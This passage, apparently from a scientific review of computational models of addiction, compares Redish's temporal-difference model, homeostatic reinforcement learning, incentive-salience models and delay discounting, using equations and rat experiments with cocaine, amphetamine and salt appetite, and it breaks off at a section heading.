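Redish does not think the negative results refute the model. He suggests that most animals take cocaine to maintain a satisfying level of it, which would explain how the rats responded to a smaller dose in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. The runaway growth in value would then occur only in the few animals that keep taking the drug when doing so becomes harder or more unpleasant, and an average over all the rats would hide it.

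This is reasonable, but the 2004 model makes no such distinction. Its equation applies to any animal that receives a dopamine surge from a drug, and it does not explain why a floor would exist in one rat but not another. Unless researchers identify the vulnerable rats before the test, they can dismiss any negative result by saying they tested the wrong animals.

Redish cites a 2013 study by Perry, Westenbroek and Becker, which identified a subset of rats that chose cocaine even when another reward was available. He says these are the same rats that will cross an electrified floor to reach cocaine. According to him, nobody knows whether they also fail to show blocking.

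A good test would select rats by their choice of cocaine or their resistance to shock, and then reduce the dose on one of two levers, as Marks and colleagues did. If Redish is right, the selected rats should come to value that lever more, and the others should value it less. The model's floor on the prediction error rules out any loss of value, so a clear fall in the lever's value among the selected rats would count against the model even in the animals it is now supposed to describe.

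Researchers could also give the same rats a blocking test. Because blocking is a difference between conditions, they would have to assign some of the selected rats to a control group, or train each rat with two new cues, one paired with a familiar cue and one not. Jaffe and colleagues did neither for their high responders, whom they chose by performance in the experiment itself.

In the second experiment by Lehmann and colleagues, one drug-exposed rat showed no extra reaction to the drug sound. Its dopamine neurons also responded less to every event than those of the other exposed rats, and looked more like the neurons of rats that had never had the drug. This suggests that animals may differ in how much a drug amplifies dopamine responses overall. However, this was only one rat, and the study did not screen any of the rats for compulsive use.

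### If dopamine is not the prediction error

All these tests assume that dopamine carries a prediction error. Jeong and colleagues reject that assumption in their rival theory, ANCCR, a form of retrospective causal learning. In ANCCR, an animal that receives a reward looks back to find which events precede it more often than expected by chance. Dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

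If that is correct, Lehmann and colleagues explain, a drug that raises dopamine would make the reward and its cues seem more important instead of creating an error that learning keeps trying to remove. The cues' learned importance could then stabilize even while each dose continued to release dopamine. Redish's premise would no longer hold, although drugs could still produce unusually strong learning about their cues.

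The dispute between ANCCR and the TD account was still open in 2026, although the mouse data from 2025 count against ANCCR. Some of the alternatives that Lehmann and colleagues mention are modified versions of TD learning, which could keep a role for drug-driven errors but would not necessarily keep Redish's equation.

Lehmann and colleagues also point to rats that press a lever to stimulate their dopamine neurons directly. The rats settle at a steady rate below the maximum, even though the stimulation keeps releasing dopamine. This is consistent with ANCCR, but also with a TD learner in which the surge adds to δ without a floor. The steady pressing is therefore evidence against the floor, but it does not show whether dopamine is a prediction error.

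## Homeostatic models of tolerance and escalation

A rat with free access to cocaine takes several doses in quick succession at the start of a session, then slows to a steady pace. It waits longer between doses when each dose is larger. Redish's model explains why a rat comes to value cocaine, but not why it pauses after a dose. Homeostatic models treat drug taking as a way to keep some internal level near a setpoint, much as drinking regulates the body's water. They explain escalating intake by slow changes in the setpoint or in the body's response to the drug.

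### Opponent processes and allostasis

Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed the opponent-process theory in 1974. A drug first causes a pleasant response, and the body produces an opposing, unpleasant one that starts later and fades more slowly. With repeated use, the opposing response becomes stronger and lasts longer. The same dose then gives less pleasure, which is tolerance, and leaves the user feeling worse afterwards, which is withdrawal. The theory describes how the two responses change over time, but not how much each dose strengthens the second one or how much more of the drug a person will take as a result.

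In 2006, Gutkin, Dehaene and Changeux built a slow opponent process into a neural model of nicotine addiction. As Dezfouli and colleagues describe it, learning in this model requires dopamine to exceed a threshold, and long exposure to nicotine pushes dopamine below it. The simulated animal then cannot learn that drug seeking has harmful consequences. Nor can it unlearn drug seeking when the drug stops coming, although real animals can.

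George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended the opponent-process idea with the concept of allostasis, in which the body stays stable by changing its set point. In their account, the opposing response has not fully faded when the person takes the next dose. The remainder builds up with repeated doses until the reward system settles at a chronically low level, and the person takes the drug largely to feel less bad.

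Experimenters can test for such a decline by implanting an electrode in a rat's brain and finding the weakest current that the rat will work to receive. A rise in this threshold means that the reward system has become less responsive. According to *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder*, the threshold rose from session to session in rats that had access to cocaine for six hours a day, but not in rats that had access for one hour. It did not return to its original level before the next session. The threshold rose before intake did, so higher intake is unlikely to be the only cause of the rise, though longer access could have caused both.

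Neither the theory nor these data quantify how far one dose moves the setpoint or how quickly it recovers. *A Computational Hypothesis for Allostasis* (2013) offers one equation for these changes, in which the reward setpoint deteriorates while a simulated person is inclined to use drugs and improves otherwise.

### A baseline that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues took a different route and added a slow change to Redish's learning equation. They kept his floor on the prediction error but subtracted a baseline, ρ, from every error. For a natural reward, the error is

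δ = r + V(next) − V(current) − ρ

and for a drug it is

δ = max{r + V(next) − V(current) + D, D} − ρ

D is again the dopamine surge. The equations have no discount factor, because each step spent waiting already costs the learner ρ. The baseline has two parts:

ρ = R̄ + κ

R̄ is a running average of recent rewards, including the drug's surge, and moves 0.5% of the way towards each new reward. κ is the part that a healthy learner does not have. Each dose moves κ 0.03% of the way towards a maximum of 2, and each natural reward moves it 0.03% of the way back towards zero.

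The rising baseline limits the drug's value. In the simulations D is 15, so the error δ cannot fall below about 15 when ρ is near zero. This minimum drops to 5 when ρ reaches 10 and to zero when ρ reaches 15, at which point the drug's value can stop growing. Because κ keeps rising, the value eventually starts to fall.

The baseline also restores blocking, which Panlilio and colleagues had found in rats, because a second cue produces almost no prediction error once the baseline has offset the surge. With these settings, however, R̄ takes about 140 doses to get halfway to its final level, so blocking should be weak in animals that have had only a few doses.

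The same baseline also reduces the value of natural rewards. By the model's equation, κ is about 0.5 after 1,000 doses and 0.9 after 2,000. A κ of 0.9 reduces a natural reward of 5 by 18%. Recovery is slow because halving κ takes about 2,300 natural rewards, and κ does not fall with time alone. A higher baseline increases the penalty for waiting, so the learner more often chooses a small immediate reward over a large delayed one.

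Limiting the drug's value makes persistence despite punishment harder to explain. In Redish's model, even a tiny surge eventually outweighs a punishment that comes before the drug. In the newer model, the drug's final value depends on the sizes of r and D. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated animal becomes insensitive to shock only if the drug is a very large reward. They set r plus D at about 17, compared with 5 for a natural reward. With these values, the animal accepted a severe shock to reach the drug after long use but not after short use.

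The model also cannot explain the pause after a dose or describe how often a rat takes cocaine within a session, because it has no variable for dose size and omits the short period of satiety after each infusion.

### Reward as a reduction in need

Satiety is central to Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Most reinforcement-learning models take the reward r as given, but this theory calculates it from the state of the body. Each regulated variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level h and a setpoint h*. The drive is a measure of the total distance from the setpoints:

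drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = drive before − drive after

The constants n and m set how steeply the drive grows with distance from the setpoint, and the theory works best when n is larger than m and m is larger than 1. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, so that with a single need the drive is the square of the distance. A drink that brings an animal from 10 units below its setpoint to 8 gives a reward of 100 − 64 = 36. From 4 units below, the same drink gives a reward of 16 − 4 = 12. At the setpoint, the reward is −4 because the drink takes the animal 2 units past it.

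Under the formula, a large unmet need also reduces the reward from meeting other needs. If food would close a gap of 2 units and the animal has no other need, the food has a reward value of 4. If the animal also has an unrelated gap of 4 units, that value falls to about 0.5. A large unmet need for a drug could therefore dull natural rewards even without a rising baseline like the one in Dezfouli and colleagues' model.

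Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes this kind of reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints, provided it discounts the future. With d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on for the drive at successive steps, the discounted sum of rewards is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The starting drive d₀ is fixed, so the animal can increase its total reward only by reducing its later drives. If γ were 1, the term with the later drives would disappear. A long detour through dangerous states would then earn as much total reward as a direct return to the setpoint, because the animal would regain everything it lost on the way out.

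Keramati and Gutkin also use the theory to model tolerance. In an experiment that they simulate, animals received alcohol every day after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature at first, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without alcohol and their temperature rose above normal. In the model, the animal learns to warm itself when the cue appears, because this keeps its temperature closer to the setpoint. This tolerance resembles Solomon and Corbit's opposing response, but it is learned and depends on the cue.

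### A setpoint for cocaine

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) applies the theory to cocaine. Each infusion quickly raises an internal variable, which then falls as the body eliminates the drug. Each infusion also slightly raises the setpoint, which falls slowly during abstinence and can move only between 100 and 200 units. The simulated rat predicts how a dose will change its internal level and presses the lever if the reward is worth the effort.

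A simplified example shows how a higher setpoint increases intake. Suppose a rat eliminates 10% of the drug in its body in each interval and each dose adds 10 units. At a level of 100, the rat loses 10 units per interval and needs one dose to replace them. At a level of 200, it loses 20 units and needs two. Doubling the setpoint therefore doubles intake, even though each dose still raises the internal level by the same amount.

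The model differs here from opponent-process theory, in which repeated use makes each dose less pleasant. If we use the squared distance from the setpoint, as in the drinking example, the first dose of a session gives a reward of 1,900 to a rat with a setpoint of 100 and 3,900 to a rat with a setpoint of 200. The escalated rat takes more because it needs more of the drug to reach its higher setpoint.

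### The fit to the escalation experiments

Keramati and colleagues used one set of parameter values to simulate a range of cocaine experiments, most of them from Serge Ahmed's laboratory. The model is mainly meant to explain why intake escalates with six hours of daily access but not with one. In the simulations, one hour of access raises the setpoint so little that it recovers fully before the next day, but after six hours some of the rise remains.

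How much intake escalates depends on the measure. *Long-lasting increase in the set point for cocaine self-administration after escalation* reports that first-hour intake in the six-hour group was "200% greater", which literally means three times as much. Across doses, however, those rats took nearly twice as much as the others. A setpoint that can only double fits the second figure better.

Other experiments had found that rats do not escalate below some minimum session length, and that above it they escalate faster as sessions get longer. In the simulations, the minimum is about three hours. If the setpoint rose and fell at constant rates, the rise over a three-hour session would be cancelled by the other 21 hours of recovery, so the setpoint would rise seven times as fast as it fell. The table gives the daily change in units of one hour's recovery.

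| Daily access | Rise during the session | Recovery afterwards | Net change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 | 23 | none, because the setpoint is already at its minimum |
| 3 hours | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 hours | 42 | 18 | +24 |
| 12 hours | 84 | 12 | +72 |

The model also reproduces the burst of doses at the start of a session, known as loading. The rat begins without cocaine in its body and takes doses as fast as the equipment allows until it reaches the setpoint. After that, it takes only enough to replace what its body eliminates. Earlier drug-regulation models that lack a learning component explain loading equally well.

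Changing the dose size produces a similar match. In the simplified example, doubling the dose to 20 units halves the number of doses needed to hold a level of 100 and leaves total intake unchanged. If the dose is very small, the effort of pressing outweighs the dose's benefit and the rat does not press. As the dose grows, the rate of pressing therefore jumps from zero to a maximum and then gradually declines. The rate of pressing is a poor measure of how much a rat values a dose, because the rat may press less often for one it values more.

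When experimenters cut access from six hours to one, intake in escalated rats fell gradually and was still elevated after two months. The simulated setpoint also fell slowly and had not fully returned to baseline after five weeks of limited access.

In the punishment experiment, a shock accompanied cocaine during a single 45-minute session. Both the six-hour and the one-hour rats sharply reduced their intake. After the shocks stopped, the six-hour rats returned to their earlier rate within one session, while the one-hour rats were still taking less after three. In the model, the six-hour rats have a greater need, so they occasionally try the lever and discover that it is safe. Some of the one-hour rats never try it. Keramati and colleagues treat this result as a model of compulsive use. But the six-hour rats did not resist the shock any better than the one-hour rats while it lasted, so the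 experiment shows faster recovery from punishment.

### Tests of new predictions

Keramati and colleagues knew all these results when they built the model. Using one set of values for so many experiments makes the fit more impressive, but the model's new predictions are a better test.

The first prediction is that a rat with a high setpoint should start pressing for smaller doses, because even a small dose relieves a large need. It should also reach a higher maximum rate of infusion, because it has to replace more drug. Across 17 rats, those that started at lower doses did reach higher maximum rates (p < 0.01). The data came from an experiment published ten years earlier. Among other possible explanations, a rat less bothered by the effort of pressing might also accept smaller doses and press more often.

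The second prediction, a burst of doses after the dose size is cut without warning, separates the model from earlier ones in which a rat takes a dose whenever the drug level falls to a fixed threshold. Suppose the setpoint is 100 and a dose adds 16 units. A rat that keeps its level as close as possible to the setpoint lets it fall to 92 and then takes a dose, which raises it to 108. If the dose unexpectedly shrinks to 2 units, the rat still waits until its level is 92, but the next dose raises it only to 94. The rat then takes several more doses in quick succession to get back to 100 before settling into a steady pace. A rat that takes a dose whenever its level falls to a threshold of 100 has no deficit to make up, so it shows no burst.

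The researchers tested this in 21 rats, which received 1 mg of cocaine per infusion for an hour and 0.125 mg for the next hour. The first two intervals between responses after the dose dropped were significantly shorter than those between the tenth and twentieth responses. This is good evidence against a simple threshold rule but weaker evidence for the setpoint model, because animals often respond faster briefly when a reward is smaller than expected. The reported averages also come from each rat's last three sessions, by which time the rats may have learned to expect the change.

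Other predictions still needed testing when the model was published. Rats that have escalated on six hours of daily access should keep their higher intake if access is cut to three hours, while rats used to one hour should not escalate on three. Testing this would be especially useful because the prediction depends on the balance between the setpoint's rise and its recovery. An escalated rat whose drug seeking has been extinguished should return to its high intake within one session of getting cocaine again, because extinction changes what the rat expects from the lever but leaves the setpoint high.

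### What the setpoint could be

In the model, a rat's first dose of cocaine has value only if the rat is already below its setpoint. Most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine, so the model implies that most start with a deficit. Keramati and colleagues suggest that bare cages cause this deficit. They cite the Rat Park experiment of 1981, in which rats living together in a large enriched colony drank much less morphine than rats in standard cages. But rats with company and other things to do might take less of a drug even if they had no initial deficit.

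Keramati and colleagues admit that a rat's distance from its setpoint can currently be measured only by its drug taking, the behaviour the setpoint is meant to explain. They propose that cocaine users regulate the output of a group of dopamine-excited neurons in the nucleus accumbens. Rats maintain a higher dopamine level during cocaine sessions after escalation, as the model would predict. A loss of D2 dopamine receptors could correspond to a higher setpoint. Studies have found fewer available D2 receptors in people addicted to cocaine and in monkeys after long use, but not consistently in the accumbens of rats whose intake has escalated.

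### Beyond cocaine, and recent work

Keramati and colleagues chose cocaine because rats regulate their intake of it closely and because no other drug had comparable data. They expect the model to extend to methamphetamine. Escalation also occurs with other drugs. *Persistent increase in the motivation to take heroin in rats* (Ahmed, Walker and Koob, 2000) compared one hour of heroin access with eleven, and *The dark side of emotion* reports that reward thresholds rise with extended access to methamphetamine, heroin and nicotine. These results suggest that other drugs may also change a setpoint, but the model would need separate rates of drug elimination, setpoint rise and setpoint recovery for each drug. In a published debate, Wise and Koob disagree about how far the relief of bad feelings explains addiction to different drugs.

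Other researchers have since applied homeostatic reinforcement learning to ordinary needs. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) uses it to explain dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) uses it to model eating over longer periods. Both support the general idea that need determines reward, but neither tests whether cocaine raises a setpoint.

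Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) tested the role of tolerance in escalation more directly in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*. They gave 37 genetically diverse rats access to cocaine for two hours a day and later for six. At three points they also gave each rat a fixed dose and measured how much it moved. In the last test, 22 rats moved less than in the first, a sign of tolerance, and 14 moved more. The two groups took similar amounts of cocaine throughout.

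A rat's behavior in the 15 minutes before a session was a better predictor. Rats that were more active before the two-hour sessions, and more often approached the place where the drug lever would appear, took more cocaine early in the six-hour phase, but the others had caught up by the end. Ramborger and colleagues conclude that attraction to drug cues drives escalation.

Intake also rose in the two-hour sessions, from the second day on, although the model predicts escalation only in sessions of at least three hours. Part of that early rise could come from the rats learning to use the lever, which the simulated rats had already learned to do.

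The finding on tolerance does not rule out a rising setpoint. A drug's effect on movement can change without any change in its effect on reward, and the researchers did not measure reward thresholds. A rat with a higher setpoint would also begin each session in greater need, which could make it more active and draw it to the lever. Measuring thresholds and lever approaches in the same rats, before their intake rises, would help show which increases first, need or attraction to the cue.

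## How bodily and drug states change the pull of cues

Homeostatic models explain drug taking by a present need, but people long past withdrawal can still feel a sudden urge when something reminds them of the drug. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson attribute this urge to the pull of the cue itself, which they call incentive salience or "wanting". They distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of receiving the reward. The quotation marks separate "wanting" from ordinary wanting, a desire based on what a person expects to get.

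Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier work and tested what capacity for reward remained after dopamine depletion. They concluded that dopamine produces neither pleasure nor reward learning, and suggested that it makes rewards and their cues attractive. In Redish's model, by contrast, dopamine drives learning. *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, also by Berridge and Robinson, adds that the brain systems for "wanting" are large and robust, while those for "liking" are small, fragile and independent of dopamine.

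Robinson and Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, first published in 1993, holds that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system lastingly over-reactive in some people. Drug cues then trigger excessive "wanting", even if the person expects little pleasure from the drug and has decided to abstain. The theory does not depend on withdrawal or on a learned value that keeps growing.

### A factor that rescales learned value

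Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put the idea into equations. They keep the value V that TD learning produces and add a factor κ (kappa) for the current state of the body and brain. κ is 1 if that state is the same as during learning. It is higher if the reward has become more attractive, as food does in hunger, and between 0 and 1 if the reward has become less attractive. The model has a multiplicative and an additive form:

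"wanting" = κr + γV(next)

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(next)

The multiplicative form describes changes in strength, and the additive form describes cues that switch between repulsive and attractive. When κ is 1, both give the ordinary learned value.

In the earlier example, a light predicted juice worth 1 and the trial then ended, so the light's learned value was 1. Suppose κ is 2 when the animal is thirsty. The animal's "wanting" for the light is then 2 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 2. If the animal has just drunk its fill and κ is 0.2, its "wanting" is 0.2. The learned value is 1 in both cases, so the light regains its pull as soon as thirst returns.

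κ multiplies only the reward that directly follows the cue. For a tone that comes one step before the light, r is 0 and "wanting" is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whether or not the animal is thirsty. An animal that has drunk its fill should therefore find the tone more attractive than the light, which is hard to believe. This is also awkward for a theory of addiction, because many of the cues that start drug seeking, such as a dealer's street, come several steps before the drug.

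### The cue for salt

The best test of κ uses a bodily state the animal has never been in, so it cannot have learned what the reward is worth in that state. Salt appetite is one such state for laboratory rats, which normally never experience it because their food contains plenty of salt.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained rats with two levers. One slid into the cage before a squirt of sugar water into the mouth, the other before a squirt of salt water three times as salty as seawater. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and backed away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then gave them drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of salt deprivation and showed them the levers again, without any squirts. From the first times the salt lever reappeared, the rats approached,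 sniffed and nibbled it almost as eagerly as the sugar lever, even though strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change.

A learner that stores only one value per cue cannot do this. Suppose the salt lever's value is −1.3 after training. It is still −1.3 when the lever first reappears, because the rat has had no new prediction error. Leaving out the salt then produces a positive error, 0 − (−1.3) = 1.3, but repeated omissions can only bring the value up to zero. McClure, Daw and Montague proposed in 2003 that "wanting" is the value learned through TD, and the salt result counts against that proposal.

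The additive form can reproduce the reversal. With a κ of 5, a value Zhang and colleagues used in their simulations, log κ is 1.61 and the lever's "wanting" becomes −1.3 + 1.61 = 0.31. The multiplicative form would give −6.5, making the lever more repulsive. A negative κ would give the right sign but reverse the ranking of similar rewards, so that the best-liked of three foods would become the most disliked when all three lost their appeal.

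The additive form has a different problem. Unless κ also depends on how well the rat has learned the association, the model predicts that rats with less training will find the salt lever more attractive. For example, a less-trained rat for which the lever is worth −0.65 would have a "wanting" of 0.96, about three times that of the fully trained rat.

An earlier experiment, *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009), used sounds as cues and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens. Before salt depletion, only the sugar sound made the neurons fire strongly. Afterwards, the salt sound made them fire at least as strongly as the sugar sound, before the rats had tasted salt again. Because firing rates cannot fall below zero, these recordings could reflect a change from neutral to attractive, which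 the multiplicative form might handle. The rats that had backed away from the lever and then nibbled it are better evidence for a full reversal.

Robinson and Berridge also measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. In the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie, Fos rose significantly when salt-depleted rats saw the salt lever, but not from salt depletion alone. This fits the idea that a cue and a bodily state combine to produce "wanting", though Fos does not measure dopamine release. Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* that salt deficiency changes how dopamine neurons respond to the taste of salt, not to a cue for it.

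### Amphetamine and sensitization

Salt depletion raises both "liking" and "wanting" for salt, so it cannot separate the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore also draw on a 2005 experiment in which rats learned that one cue led to a second, and the second to sugar. The first cue should produce the largest TD error because it is the earliest sign of the sugar, while the second should have the strongest pull because it comes just before the sugar. With sugar worth 1, doubling κ raises "wanting" for the second cue from 1 to 2 and leaves the first at 0.9.

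Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, followed by a month without it to let sensitization develop. The researchers recorded from the ventral pallidum with and without a fresh dose. In untreated rats, the neurons responded most to the first cue, as expected if they signalled prediction error. Sensitization and a fresh dose each shifted the response towards the second cue, and together they shifted it further. The response to the sugar did not change. The shift appeared the first time the rats met the cue in the new state, so it did not depend on relearning.

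In other experiments, injecting amphetamine into the accumbens had a similar effect. Rats pressed more for sugar while a sugar cue was present but returned to their usual rate when the cue ended, so the amphetamine had not simply made them more active.

The recordings support the model only if the second cue has the strongest pull, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. The assumption is plausible because the rats put their noses into the sugar dish more during the second cue than during the first.

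A bigger difficulty for a theory of addiction is that the reward was sugar. Even if sensitization to amphetamine makes sugar cues more attractive, that does not by itself explain why a person addicted to amphetamine pursues the drug above everything else. The same problem applies to Lehmann and colleagues' finding that responses to all cues were stronger after opioids. Zhang and colleagues assign a separate κ to each kind of reward and allow some spillover between them, but leave the rule for this to future models.

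### Does revaluation require a model of the world?

Berridge returned to the problem with Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist who had helped develop the TD account of dopamine. In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue that κ implicitly depends on knowledge a model-free learner lacks. Learning is Pavlovian when a cue predicts an outcome whatever the animal does, and most theorists had assumed that such learning only stores values.

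To choose the right κ, the learner must know that the lever predicts salt specifically, not just something bad. It must also separate the immediate reward r from the total value V and know which state comes next. Knowing rewards and transitions between states amounts to having a model of the world, so Dayan and Berridge describe the κ equation as a shortcut that looks one step ahead and relies on stored values after that.

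Blocking provides separate evidence that animals learn which reward a cue predicts. In a 2011 study by McDannald and colleagues, blocking weakened when a new reward replaced the old one, although the two were equally valuable. If the animals had stored only a value, the change would have produced no prediction error, and the new cue should have stayed blocked.

An ordinary planner would still struggle to value the salt lever correctly, because it could predict salt but its past experience of strong salt is all unpleasant. In lever-pressing experiments, rats that had acquired an aversion to sugar often kept working for it until they tasted it again, whereas the salt rats changed their behavior without tasting salt again. Dayan and Berridge suggest that evolution may have built some revaluations into regions below the cortex, since rats without a cortex can still revalue what they have learned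 about salt, but they admit that nobody has yet specified the full computation.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler mechanism. Their learner stores a separate TD value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weights each one by the current need:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Here V₁ is a cue's value for the first kind of reward, and m₁ is a weight for how much the animal currently needs that reward. If the salt lever's stored salt value is 1, changing the weight for salt from −1 to 1 makes the lever attractive at once. The learner must keep track of reward types but doesn't have to predict the next state. This weakens the claim that instant revaluation needs planning, though the brain must still supply the right weight in a bodily state the animal has never been in.

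Experiments can also distinguish the proposal from κ. Under the proposal, doubling a need doubles the pull of every cue for that reward, so the pull of the tone before the light would rise from 0.9 to 1.8. In the amphetamine experiment, only the response to the second cue grew, which favours κ, but a drug may not act like a natural need. In support of their model, Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from 19 dopamine neurons. In seven of them, the response to a reward's value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. This is suggestive, but all the recordings came from one monkey.

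Dopamine release can also change without relearning. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine released in response to a food cue, with no further pairing of cue and food.

### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking

Cues attract some animals more than others. When a lever slides into the cage shortly before food arrives in a dish, some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and gnaw it, although this does nothing to bring the food. Others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish. In 2011, Flagel and colleagues found that the lever caused a substantial rise in dopamine only in sign-trackers, whose behaviour was also more sensitive to drugs that block dopamine. An ordinary TD learner does not explain this difference, since both groups receive the same pairings of lever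 and food.

*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* combines two learning systems to explain why some rats approach the lever (sign-tracking) and others approach the food dish (goal-tracking). A model-free system stores separate values for features such as the lever and the dish, while a model-based system predicts the food. Rats go to the lever when the model-free system dominates and to the dish when the model-based system does. Sign-tracking should therefore persist for a time after the food loses its value, while goal-tracking should decline at once.

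Several experiments support this. Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained rats to associate a lever with sugar, then made the sugar unpleasant by pairing it with illness while the lever was absent. Sign-tracking increased afterwards. In *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like*, devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* found that rats which later became sign-trackers had not reduced their response to a light after the food it signalled was paired with illness, although they had learned the aversion as well as the other rats.

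Derman and colleagues, however, found that devaluation did reduce sign-tracking. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* criticises their study for having no goal-trackers for comparison, and adds that a model-free learner can also adjust to devaluation, only more slowly. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*, four or five pairings of the food with illness in the test cage sharply reduced both sign-tracking and goal-tracking. Sign-tracking thus seems harder to change than goal-tracking, but not immune to devaluation.

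The salt rats are hard to explain this way, because their attraction to a lever changed immediately. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a bodily need acts directly on a cue's value, whereas illness adds a new association that must compete with the old one. They also suggest that long training may blur the prediction of a particular taste into a prediction of "something tasty", which an aversion to that taste would not affect. This could reconcile the findings, but it also makes a model-based learner harder to distinguish from a model-free one.

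### What κ leaves free

The κ model predicts that a change of state will alter the pull of a cue immediately, without changing what the animal has learned, and that the effect will come and go with the cue. The experiments on salt and amphetamine support these predictions. But researchers have no way to measure κ apart from the behaviour or neural firing it is meant to explain. Zhang and colleagues chose the values of κ in their simulations for illustration, and used the additive form of the model for salt and the multiplicative form for amphetamine. With this much freedom, the model can reproduce almost any rise or fall in "wanting".

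A setpoint like the one in the homeostatic models could supply the missing rule for how natural needs change κ. The κ model also has no equation for how much each drug dose raises κ or how long the rise lasts, so it cannot predict how fast an animal will sensitize.

Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, in *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations*, a 2023 preprint with Redish among its authors, object that a salience of 2 simply makes a reward of 5 act like a reward of 10. It would also double an unexpected cost, so a person with strong drug "wanting" should be unusually easy to deter. They propose a salience that comes from prediction errors and feeds back into learning:

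V(current) ← V(current) + ακδ

They keep Redish's floor on δ but apply it only to drug deliveries, which repairs the fault in his original equation. Apart from a term for delay, their salience is

κ = 1 + log[(δ + δ̄)² + 1]

where δ̄ is the average prediction error in that state. In a state where errors have averaged 1, as they might after many drug doses, a new error of 1 gets a weight of 2.6 and an error of −1 gets a weight of only 1. Good outcomes therefore change the learned value more than equally bad ones. Serious harm still counts heavily, however, because the square makes an error of −3 weigh as much as an error of 1.

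This defines salience but no longer explains what κ originally explained. The new salience depends on past errors, not on the state of the body, and has no effect when δ is zero. Under these equations, a salt-depleted rat would still back away from the salt lever the first time it reappeared.

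## Delay discounting and impulsive choice

A drug cue motivates drug use immediately, but much of the harm comes months or years later. Delay discounting, the fall in an outcome's value with delay, determines how much that later harm affects the choice to use. In the TD equations, the discount factor γ sets how steep this fall is. A person who discounts steeply could choose the drug even if her prediction errors are normal and her body has no unmet need.

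### Two discount functions

With a constant γ, discounting is exponential, meaning that each day of delay removes the same fraction of the value:

V = Aγ^t

Here A is the size of the reward and t is the delay. The choices of people and animals usually fit a hyperbolic function better:

V = A/(1 + kt)

The discount rate k replaces γ, but a larger k means steeper discounting. A reward loses half its value after a delay of 1/k, which is 20 days if k is 0.05 per day.

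A person with this k who can have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in 30 days takes the 50, because the delayed 100 is worth 100/(1 + 1.5) = 40 dollars to her now. If both payments move 60 days later, she prefers the 100. The table compares her with an exponential discounter who also values the 100 dollars in 30 days at 40 dollars now, which corresponds to a γ of about 0.97 per day.

| Discounting | Delays | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
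|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | 0 and 30 days | 50 | 40 |
| Hyperbolic | 60 and 90 days | 12.5 | 18.2 |
| Exponential | 0 and 30 days | 50 | 40 |
| Exponential | 60 and 90 days | 8.0 | 6.4 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers the larger, later reward of 100 until ten days before the smaller, sooner reward of 50 is due, then switches to the 50. The exponential discounter never switches, because adding the same delay to both rewards shrinks their values in the same proportion. A drinker who resolves on Monday to stay sober at Saturday's party and then drinks there behaves like the hyperbolic discounter.

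### How researchers measure k

Researchers usually offer a series of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later, and look for the indifference point, where a person chooses each equally often. If someone is indifferent between 40 now and 100 in 30 days, the hyperbolic equation gives k = (100/40 − 1)/30 = 0.05. Some tasks adjust the immediate sum after each answer. Researchers using the Monetary Choice Questionnaire instead estimate k from the pattern of answers to 27 fixed questions. Because k varies widely between people, most analyses use its natural logarithm, ln(k).

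An alternative is to plot the indifference points and measure the area under the curve. *Impulsive delayed reward discounting as a genetically-influenced target for drug abuse prevention* notes that this measure, unlike k, does not assume that the curve is a hyperbola.

### Rational addiction and broken resolutions

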